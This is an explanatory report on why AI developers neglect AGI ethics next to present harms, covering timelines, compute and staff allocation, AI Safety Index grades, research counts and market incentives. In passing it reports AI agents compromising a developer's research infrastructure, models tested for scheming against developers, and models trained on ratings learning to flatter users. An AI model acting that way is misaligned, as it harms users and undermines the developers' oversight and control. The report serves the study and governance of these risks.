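# Getting AI developers to attend to AGI ethics as well as present harms: obstacles and incentives

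## What AGI ethics asks of a company, and how it differs from near-term AI ethics

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The developers closest to it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general AI models and also sell products that run on them, so they face two sets of ethical questions. Near-term AI ethics covers the moral questions that current AI products raise, such as bias, privacy, misinformation and harm to vulnerable users. AGI ethics covers those that come with building AGI: whether anyone can control such systems, who holds power through them, who benefits, who has agreed to the risk, and whether the systems themselves have moral claims.

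Definitions of AGI vary. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, plan for a system that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, prefer milestones based on what a company would do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say that a "superhuman AI researcher" exists at roughly the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French nonprofit SaferAI, thinks that the term AGI made more sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, and that it has lost some of its meaning now that systems are fairly general, according to HotNews.ro's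 *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Because definitions vary, a company's promise that takes effect "at AGI" is not binding until the company says which test a system has to pass.

### The questions a company has to answer

The near-term questions are more familiar. A company needs to check for bias, such as whether a model that ranks job applicants scores the same CV lower under a different name. It has to protect privacy by deciding whether a model may learn from what customers type, and by finding out whether a stranger could then extract it. It also has to decide whether a voice tool will imitate a candidate in the week before an election, which could spread misinformation, and how a chatbot should respond when a teenager describes a plan for suicide, where the risk is harm to the user. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024)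 adds intellectual property and the energy that AI systems consume.

The AGI questions begin with loss of control. If a model becomes able to do the work of the company's own researchers, the company must decide what evidence it needs before letting the model help build its successor, and what to do if that evidence never comes. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems improve themselves without people. It commits to slowing or stopping development of systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Part of the difficulty is that a system gets harder to supervise as it becomes more capable than its supervisor. Shah and colleagues therefore plan to use AI to help oversee AI.

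Concentration of power raises the separate question of who may give orders to a system that can replace a whole research staff, and who outside the company can overrule those orders. OpenAI holds that AGI must be democratically governed, and it wants the law to require developers to publicly track their progress towards AI self-improvement. Requiring disclosure would still fall far short of giving the public a share in the decision.

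To address the distribution of gains, a company has to say who would receive the income that now goes to wages if its systems could do most office work, and whether a country without its own developer would get any of it. OpenAI says automated research can lower the cost of advanced intelligence so that people everywhere benefit. This covers prices but leaves open what happens to people who lose their salaries.

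Consent to risk is the question of what chance of catastrophe a company may impose on people who never bought its product, and which of them have agreed to it. Economists would call the harm an external cost because it falls on people other than the company that causes it. OpenAI writes that whether and how to proceed with rapid self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". By that standard, OpenAI cannot make the decision alone.

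The moral status of AI systems is the least settled of the five. A company has to decide which findings about a model would require it to change how it trains, copies or deletes that model. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #197*, describes a recent paper from CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, that calls for "neutralization" of AI systems so that there are no grounds for claiming they deserve rights. Zvi thinks this is a terrible idea that would damage the models' abilities and alignment and turn them against people. He says anyone who doesn't want such systems to exist should consider not building them. Both positions assume that developers can influence the traits relevant to moral status. If they can, a company with no policy on moral status still makes a choice about those traits each time it trains a model.

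Most of the technical work that developers call AGI safety addresses the control question and largely leaves out the other four. Shah and colleagues sort the risks into misuse by people, misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. They exclude structural risks because a developer can do less about them and they often require new norms or institutions. That limit is fair for a technical paper, but a company could carry out the whole programme well and still have no answer on power, gains, consent or moral status.

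Near-term AI ethics also has more evidence to draw on than AGI ethics. A company can test for bias by running the same CV through its model under two names and comparing the scores. Work on severe harms has to come before clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them, because a company cannot wait for a loss of control and then adjust. Shah and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma. Inside a company, the team working on AGI often has only an argument to present, whereas the team working on bias can point to a complaint or a failed test.

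The terms "ethics" and "safety" don't cleanly separate present harms from long-term ones. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position, and that a biased policing system is a safety matter for the people it affects. Two research camps have argued for years over which problems deserve attention, and a company has to answer to both.

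### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

People often mark the difference with the words "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers using these terms conflated at least five things: when an issue arises, how advanced the technology is, how well the issue is understood, how high the stakes are and for how many people, and how long the consequences last. Sometimes a single author switches between them. For example, one guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly with much more advanced AI.

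Prunkl and Whittlestone reduce the distinction between near-term and long-term issues to four dimensions, each of them a spectrum. Capabilities range from those of today's systems to those of far more advanced ones, and impacts range from immediate to far in the future. Certainty ranges from well-understood problems to speculative ones, and extremity ranges from small-scale to large-scale harms. The table also has a column for duration, which is on their longer list, because a company may be able to reverse one harm and not another. Three issues show how much the dimensions can vary independently.

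| Issue | Systems involved | When effects arrive | Certainty | Scale | How long effects last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faked recording of an election candidate | Today's | Within days | Well understood | One electorate | Usually short, unless it swings the result |
| AI products that live on personal data change what people expect to keep private | Today's | Gradually, over decades | Speculative | Whole societies | Perhaps for good |
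| A developer loses control of an automated AI researcher | More advanced than today's | Perhaps 2027, perhaps after 2040 | Disputed | Possibly everyone | Possibly for good |

The faked recording is near-term in every column. The loss of control is supposed to be long-term in every column, but it could happen before privacy norms have finished changing. The privacy example, which comes from Prunkl and Whittlestone, starts with products already on sale but is long-term in every other column. They say the same of current algorithms entrenching inequality, and they worry that researchers neglect such issues because neither the near-term nor the long-term camp sees them as its own.

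This confusion has derailed arguments. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, argued against the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticizing, had never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything.

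An executive who puts off a question as "long-term" may mean that current models lack the capability in question, which a test can check, or that it is years away, which is a matter for forecasts. The executive may also mean that nobody can usefully work on the question yet. Andrew Ng, the machine-learning researcher, took that view when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It helps to ask which of these the executive means before arguing back.

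### How soon: the dates as of late 2026

Of the meanings of "long-term", distance in time has become the least accurate. Häggström recalls that the most respected analysis of 2020 put its median date for transformative AI three decades away. By 2024 many estimates were under ten years, and he proposed dropping the term because it is confusing to call something "long-term" when leading experts think it may happen this decade. Bristow and colleagues reach the same view, arguing that bias will persist for the foreseeable future and that failures of control may do significant harm within ten years.

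The developers have since set their own dates. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the 2028 target an internal goal and said the company might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro, citing *The Guardian*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed at least one human intervention.

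Google DeepMind is less exact. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour safeguards the company could put in place quickly. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's personal forecast is a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028, according to a link listed in the show notes of *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction* (Shapira, 2026).

Some outside forecasters expect it sooner still. On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Before this update, the most bullish of them had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR,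 an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in all their modelled forecasts.

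This is a large change to rest mainly on one report about one company, and the group says it published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though probably none that would overturn the conclusion. The group has also changed direction before. In January 2026 the press reported that it had pushed its forecasts back to the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and to 2034 for superintelligence. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known forecaster, had moved his median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid 2028.

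Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to surpass human experts later than Kokotajlo does. In a conversation between the two, published on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which AI systems find more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, producing better AI systems that find further efficiencies. Erdil does not think the evidence yet justifies much confidence that such a loop would get far before stalling.

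Some experimental evidence supports caution. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, the journalist Thompson cites an international team that found in July 2026 that AI agents could not tell when they had solved a problem adequately and did not abandon unpromising approaches. The team got similar results when it repeated the work with newer models in September. However, Anthropic's developers each contribute at least eight times as much code as in early 2025, and the company's model, Claude, has become about three times as likely since 2024 to suggest a better research direction when a researcher has gone wrong.

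The disagreement matters less for a company's planning than it seems to. A board that accepted all of Erdil's numbers would still face a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is within many of its members' terms.

### What it means to prioritise

A company can talk about AGI a great deal while committing few resources to it. Its priorities show in where it puts money, staff, computing power, senior leaders' time, and the authority to delay a product, all of which it could have used for something else.

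AGI ethics asks a company to fund research that no customer has ordered and to pay outsiders to check the results. It also requires staff, who need counting separately from money because a funded post can stand empty and a safety researcher can spend half the year helping with a launch. Experiments on how to oversee a model need chips that could otherwise train the next one or serve paying users. Executives and directors need to spend time on these questions when nothing has gone wrong. Finally, a particular person or body needs the authority to hold back a training run or a release against the wishes of colleagues whose targets depend on it.

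Events at OpenAI in 2026 show why it is a mistake to treat one of these as a stand-in for the rest. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, so someone evidently had the authority to delay. The company shifted computing power as well, using most of its experiments on Astra, its top class of model, between 20 July and 6 August to test safety and security improvements.

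The next restriction went differently. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, and OpenAI confined the model to more secure research environments. The chips allotted to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, while allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI itself concludes that computing power freed by a new control will go to other research. So a company can restrict its most dangerous model and still work at nearly the same overall pace, with little of the freed computing power going to safety unless someone has the authority to direct it there.

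The same five resources also measure attention to near-term concerns such as bias and privacy, so the two can be compared. Some work counts towards both. Monitoring a coding agent for misbehaviour, for example, protects current customers, and OpenAI also describes it as where its alignment work starts. More attention to AGI therefore need not reduce attention to present harms, but it can if a company takes the people and chips from the teams that handle those harms.

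A board member, employee, investor, regulator or campaigner who wants a developer to take AGI ethics seriously has to move some of the company's resources towards it without stripping the work on present harms, or at least judge whether the company has done so. The first step is to find out where the company's attention goes now, which outside gradings such as the AI Safety Index try to measure. The next is to understand why the market rewards work on present harms first, and how to argue for AGI ethics without drawing attention away from those harms. The remaining steps are meant to make the change last. They start with the company's written commitments and the people inside it who can insist on them, then move on to agreements between competitors, legal duties, liability and insurance.

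## How to measure where a company's attention goes

Developers rarely publish how they divide their staff, money and computing power between present harms and AGI. Outsiders have to infer this from partial evidence: who works on what, how the company uses its chips, what its researchers publish, which risks it tests for, and what it says it plans to do. Each is easy to misread alone, so it helps to gather all five for the same company and period.

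Much of what companies call safety work doesn't fit neatly under either present harms or AGI, so an outsider sorting it needs four headings: present harms, AGI, both, and product work. Research on whether long conversations make a user emotionally dependent on a chatbot belongs under present harms, and a test of whether a model hides its aims from its developer belongs under AGI. Monitoring coding agents for misbehaviour belongs under both. A method that mainly makes a chatbot follow instructions better is product work, even when the company calls it "alignment", the field's word for getting AI systems to act as people intend.

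| Evidence | What to ask for | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Full-time technical staff on each kind of work, counting each person once | Whether a question is anybody's job | Team names are elastic, and safety staff may spend their time on launches |
| Computing power | Share of the total, by use, over a stated period | What the company gives up for the work | Safety and capability experiments look alike |
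| Publications | Papers per year by topic, and the total | What researchers work on and may talk about | Companies keep some work secret, and results depend on search terms and categories |
| Evaluations | Which risks the company tests for, when, and who checks | Which risks could affect a release | A bad result may have no consequence |
| Stated plans | Actions, dates, thresholds and a responsible person | What outsiders can later hold the company to | General principles can pass for a plan |

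### Staff, computing power and money

Headcounts are the clearest evidence of where a company's attention goes, but they are among the hardest to get. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked each company how many full-time technical people worked in its safety research teams, and whether each team dealt with immediate product safety or longer-term research. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta also named its teams, but none of the three gave a headcount. The only headcount in the published answers came from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, which reported at least ten people in a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

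If a company doesn't publish its own figure, an outsider can count the people listed on its safety papers in a year and check how many still work there. This count misses anyone who doesn't publish, so it is better for following one company over time than for comparing two companies.

Company accounts only partly show how a lab uses its computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one leading lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure combines safety research with work on building stronger models. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use, so a share that is accurate one month may be wrong the next. Cloud providers can see whether a job trains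 a model or serves one, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and safety research can also advance capabilities. Gan's own model assumes that safety gets 5% of computing power, but this figure is part of a scenario and was not measured.

When a company pledges a percentage of its computing power, it matters which total the percentage refers to. In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured to date on aligning superintelligence, over four years. If a company's total then grows tenfold, 20% of the old total is 2% of the new one. It therefore makes sense to ask a company what share of this year's total went to each kind of work, and who decided what counted. The request seems reasonable, since OpenAI has published how its allocation to Astra-class work changed from one week to the next in August 2026 and so evidently keeps detailed records.

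Grants to outside researchers are easier to compare because companies announce them. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research that the UK AI Security Institute created. It has also budgeted $2 million for research on AI and mental health. On this narrow measure, OpenAI gives nearly four times as much to AGI as to one prominent present harm. Larger sums can be less informative. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, had committed $25 billion, but this covers curing diseases as well as "AI resilience", and OpenAI didn't say in its answer how much goes to each.

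### Tests and stated plans

A company's list of tests is good evidence of which risks it takes seriously enough to look for. OpenAI's standard launch tests now include simulated conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance that adapt to the model's answers, which count as attention to present harms. Tests of whether a model can do AI research unaided or schemes against its developer count as attention to AGI. Reviewers for the Index praised Anthropic's AGI-related tests and noted that xAI had no data on its models' ability to do AI research.

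The timing of outside tests matters as much as the list of them. OpenAI reported that outside testers finished their work only after the company had begun using the model broadly internally. That delay matters a great deal for loss of control, because a very capable model could first do damage in the company's own research systems. It might not matter much for a chatbot's bias, since the public isn't using the model yet. An outsider should also find out who edits the results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both keep the final say over what their published model documents include about outside tests.

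Plans are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to overrate. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a plan for ensuring that the AGI they are trying to build "will remain controllable, safe and beneficial". The published answers were:

- OpenAI: yes, publicly, with a link to a statement of its approach to safety and alignment
- Meta: yes, publicly, with a link to its safety framework
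- Anthropic: yes, internally, with a link to its compliance framework
- Z.ai: yes, internally, because the field is moving fast and solutions remain uncertain
- Google DeepMind: no answer shown

When the Institute's researchers looked for such plans, they found "no explicit strategy" explaining how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would ensure control or alignment of AGI, though they did find regular updates to research and planning. They found no strategy at Meta either, only signs that it had begun to engage with the subject. None of the nine companies had published a numerical limit on the chance that control would fail.

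Some of these answers depend on what counts as a strategy. The Institute's researchers conclude that Google DeepMind has no explicit strategy, although they list and summarise the long technical plan by Shah and colleagues, which the company had already published. Another reader might call that plan a strategy for part of the problem. The yes answers are also weaker than they sound. A safety framework sets out how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models, and a company can have one without knowing how it would control AGI.

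A company's wording is another clue to where its attention goes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's description of its investment in safety research. The description lists research awards, university centres and a laboratory but gives no sums or dates, so readers can't tell from it whether the investment was growing. A thorough framework is also little evidence of attention to present harms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that most developers' frameworks contain no trigger for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do.

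### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Index combines much of this evidence. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute collected public documents, test results and press reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Seven outside reviewers, a mix of AI researchers and governance experts, then gave the companies grades from A to F in the domains they knew best. They graded against written standards rather than ranking the companies, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades.

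Two of the domains correspond roughly to the two sets of ethical demands. "Current harms" has nine indicators, whose topics include safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military use. "Existential safety" has four: the company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models used internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The table shows the grades as points on the American scale, where an A is 4, an F is 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3.

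| Company | Current harms | Existential safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- (2.7) | D+ (1.3) | 1.4 |
| OpenAI | C (2.0) | D+ (1.3) | 0.7 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.0) | D (1.0) | 1.0 |
| Meta | D- (0.7) | F (0) | 0.7 |
| Z.ai | C- (1.7) | F (0) | 1.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- (1.7) | F (0) | 1.7 |
| xAI | F (0) | F (0) | 0 |
| DeepSeek | D- (0.7) | F (0) | 0.7 |
| Mistral | F (0) | F (0) | 0 |
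| Average | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The nine companies average about 1.3 for current harms and 0.4 for existential safety, the lowest average of any domain. The next lowest, governance and risk assessment, both average about 1.0. Taken at face value, the scores show companies doing poorly on present harms and far worse on AGI.

Ranking companies by the gap column alone would be misleading, because it would put xAI ahead of Anthropic. xAI and Mistral have no gap because they fail both domains. Anthropic has one of the wider gaps, even though it has the highest grade in current harms and shares the highest in existential safety.

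The averages are also an unreliable measure of attention, partly because the standards differ between domains. The current harms grade mostly covers how products behave now, whereas a B in existential safety requires technical pathways "likely to prevent catastrophic risks", which is an unsolved research problem. A company could put half its researchers on that problem and still deserve a D. It could also lose marks for making the danger worse, since the description of an F includes increasing exposure to catastrophe.

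The current-harms grades may also be too generous. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the Institute agrees that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the damage. It lists psychosis, the erosion of independent thinking and effects on schools among the harms that are hard to count. If the true record is worse than 1.3, the difference between the domains shrinks.

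A company that discloses little loses more marks for existential safety than for current harms, because anyone can run a safety benchmark on a model they have access to, but only the company can publish its strategy for AGI. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- for current harms and an F for existential safety. The Institute points out that Chinese companies deal with safety largely through regulators, which may partly explain why they make fewer voluntary commitments. It also admits that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice and cannot verify what companies report.

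Finally, the Institute has its own position on AI. Its purpose is to reduce large-scale risks, and in 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. That year its co-founder Max Tegmark said, in an interview that Silva quotes, that other issues "cease to even matter" once humanity is extinct. One of the Index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The reviewers are independent, but some hold strong views. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor on the panel, called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the grades.

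None of this makes the grades wrong, and a sceptic can use the public evidence sheets to regrade the companies. Since 35 of the 37 indicators carry over from the previous edition, the safest way to use the Index is probably to follow one company in one domain across editions and read the evidence behind any grade that changes.

### What company researchers publish

The Index also includes a count of papers relevant to extreme risks, from 2023 to May 2026. Anthropic has 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba Cloud 4, and the other four companies have none. Anthropic's count rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell from 13 to 9. These counts don't show whether safety became a larger or smaller share of each company's research, because they don't include its total number of papers.

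In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read each paper's title and abstract and put it in the best-fitting category. Of the 80 papers, 39% were about better ways of training models on human feedback, and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Another 13% were about robustness to unusual inputs, 11% about safety evaluations and 4% about power-seeking by AI systems. One paper was about "model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive so they can study them, and none were about how to control an AI system that might be working against its developer.

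Those figures are now out of date. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor outside researchers on topics that include control and model organisms. A count of zero can also be misleading. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on safety between multiple AI systems, but they knew that DeepMind had done relevant work, including a set of tests called Melting Pot. The count missed this work for reasons such as the first author's employer or a title without the right keywords. A coding error also caused an earlier version of the study to omit other papers.

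In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched much more widely and reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the Index. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. The language model then assigned each paper to one of eight categories.

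Company research was concentrating on alignment and on testing models before release. Attention to bias had waned so much that Strauss and colleagues describe it as a subject only academics now pursue. They also searched all the generative AI papers for high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. About 4% of company papers dealt with any of these. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found 9 company papers on medical settings, 8 on misinformation, and none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

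The direction of this finding is more convincing than the exact percentage. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. Universities did little better, at 6%. Publications also give an incomplete view of a company's work. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons. This group also has a position of its own, since it campaigns for outside researchers to get access to data on how people use AI products.

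A newer count by Silva covers the whole field rather than individual companies. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share on AI safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, against 78% of the ethics papers. Part of that gap arises because the study defined ethics papers as those about harms to people and groups. The definitions less easily explain the growth in safety research, which fits the shift that Strauss and colleagues saw at companies.

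Paper counts don't measure quality, and two papers that someone has checked may be worth more than twenty unchecked ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%.

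### How both findings can be true

The Index reviewers found companies weakest on AGI, while the paper counts show them moving towards alignment and away from present harms. The findings differ partly because the reviewers judged whether a company's preparations are adequate for what it is building, which a count of papers doesn't measure. A company can publish more on alignment every year, and its preparations can still fall behind if its models improve faster.

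Strauss and colleagues define their alignment category to include making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", and they also put deception and power-seeking there. A paper on getting a chatbot to give better answers is therefore counted together with one on whether a model tries to gain power, and the total can grow because of either.

Training on human feedback is the clearest case. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. It began as a safety technique, but it also makes products more useful, so companies have a commercial reason to pursue it. It works only as long as people can judge the answers. Some of the human-feedback papers in the count by Delaney and colleagues address this problem, for example by having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Those papers belong under AGI, while papers that only improve today's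 ratings do not.

Such training can fail to reduce present harms, or even add to them. People often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter. One Index reviewer said that alignment is arguably working "too well" in cases of psychosis and suicide, because the model goes along with what the user wants. A company could do a great deal of this research without making a teenager in crisis any safer or learning any more about how to supervise an automated researcher.

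Control is also only one of the questions in AGI ethics. The Index's strategy indicator covers how a company would prevent extreme concentrations of power and distribute the benefits of AGI, which paper counts miss. Consent to risk and the moral status of AI systems need a separate search. There is a little to find on moral status. Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers, for instance, includes the welfare of AI models among its subjects.

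The evidence therefore suggests that companies have let published research on bias and deployment harms dwindle without developing credible plans for AGI. It doesn't establish that one caused the other. Neither the grades nor the counts record whether researchers who once studied bias now work on alignment or on products.

### Detecting safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting ordinary product work or publicity as progress on safety. One Index reviewer accused companies of this when they promote their products as safer than the alternatives despite only marginal differences on the largest risks. The companies' claims may be accurate for some risks. A chatbot that refuses more rude requests than its competitor is safer in one respect, but we can't tell from this whether its developer could control a successor.

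A useful test is whether the company would have done the same work if it cared only about pleasing customers. If so, the work may still be valuable, but it is poor evidence that the company chose to give something up for safety. Delaney and colleagues warn that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research, so two people should sort the work separately and compare their answers. Where they can't agree, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number. Suppose one reader counts all 80 papers from 2022 to 2024 as AGI work, while another treats the 31 on human feedback as product work. The share that counts towards AGI is then between 61% and 100%, though a closer look at the other categories could change that range.

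Another measure is whether the work changed a decision. A test that led a company to delay a release or withdraw a feature is stronger evidence than a long list of tests that every model passed. At xAI, reviewers found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, so a worrying result there may have no effect.

A company's public statements are worth comparing with its political activity. Reviewers saw a gap between reassuring messages and conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI, for example, has called for global institutions that could slow development when needed, but it opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law. A company can have sound objections to a particular bill, so the question is which binding rule it would support instead.

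The most productive step for investors, board members and others with access to a company may be to send it the same few questions every year. These would ask, separately for present harms and for AGI, how many full-time staff work on the issue, what share of computing power goes to it, and which releases changed because of a safety finding. Any refusal to answer is worth recording with the date, and a refusal to provide a figure the company gave the year before is worth a follow-up question.

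## Why the market rewards work on present harms first

When a chatbot insults people, the business that pays for it can complain or switch to a competitor, and the developer soon loses money. If a developer lost control of an automated AI researcher, most of the damage would fall on people who had never dealt with the company. That difference largely explains why developers are better prepared for present harms than for AGI, and why they neglect some present harms.

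### What a company stands to lose

The market mostly rewards work on the present harms that paying customers notice. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some present harms fall on people other than the developer or its customers. A person who appears in a fake sexual image suffers the harm, while the developer whose model produced it may lose nothing. Bias can work the same way, because the employer pays for a hiring tool and the applicant it wrongly rejects is not a customer. This may be one reason company research on bias has dwindled.

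The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares these external costs to pollution and tobacco. It adds that companies may underinvest when a long time passes between a decision and its consequences. No direct studies of safety investment in the AI market existed when it came out, so this argument relies on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

A company could not lose more than it owns, even if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that this limit matters in practice.

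Suppose a safeguard makes a disaster less likely. Its value to society is the change in probability times the loss. For the company, the loss cannot exceed its assets:

value to the company = change in probability × the smaller of the loss and the company's assets

If a disaster would cost society $100 trillion and wipe out a company worth $1 trillion, a safeguard that cuts the risk by one percentage point is worth $1 trillion to society and $10 billion to the company. If the company pays $50 billion for the safeguard, society gets back twenty times the cost, but the company is $40 billion worse off. These numbers are illustrative, though the company's size is realistic. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round, and it then sought a $2 trillion valuation in its public offering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk'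 to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

For smaller harms, reducing the risk can be worth as much to the company as to society. If a company risks a $500 million settlement over a chatbot's advice, cutting the probability of that settlement by one percentage point is worth $5 million to the company and, if the settlement matches the harm, the same amount to society. This depends on the victims being able to sue and win.

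Ten billion dollars does not pay for much delay. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available, or about $9.3 billion over three months. Anthropic could use the chips for other work during a delay, but it would still need revenue to pay for them. It has $475 billion of computing commitments over the next decade, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that it cannot cancel most of them.

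Slower growth can cost even more. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's valuation by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue, which had risen 45% in three months but still counted as a slowdown. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 4% fall is $40 billion. Cutting the risk of total ruin by one percentage point is worth only 1% of a company's value, so if a delay that achieves this lowers the value by more than 1%, the owners lose money.

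The limit on losses also weakens the incentive to make a disaster less severe. A safeguard that cut the damage from $100 trillion to $50 trillion, without making the disaster less likely, would save society a great deal but be worth nothing to the company, which would be bankrupt either way.

Investors do hear about these dangers. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its October 2026 share filing to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But such a filing is meant to tell investors what could hurt their investment. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

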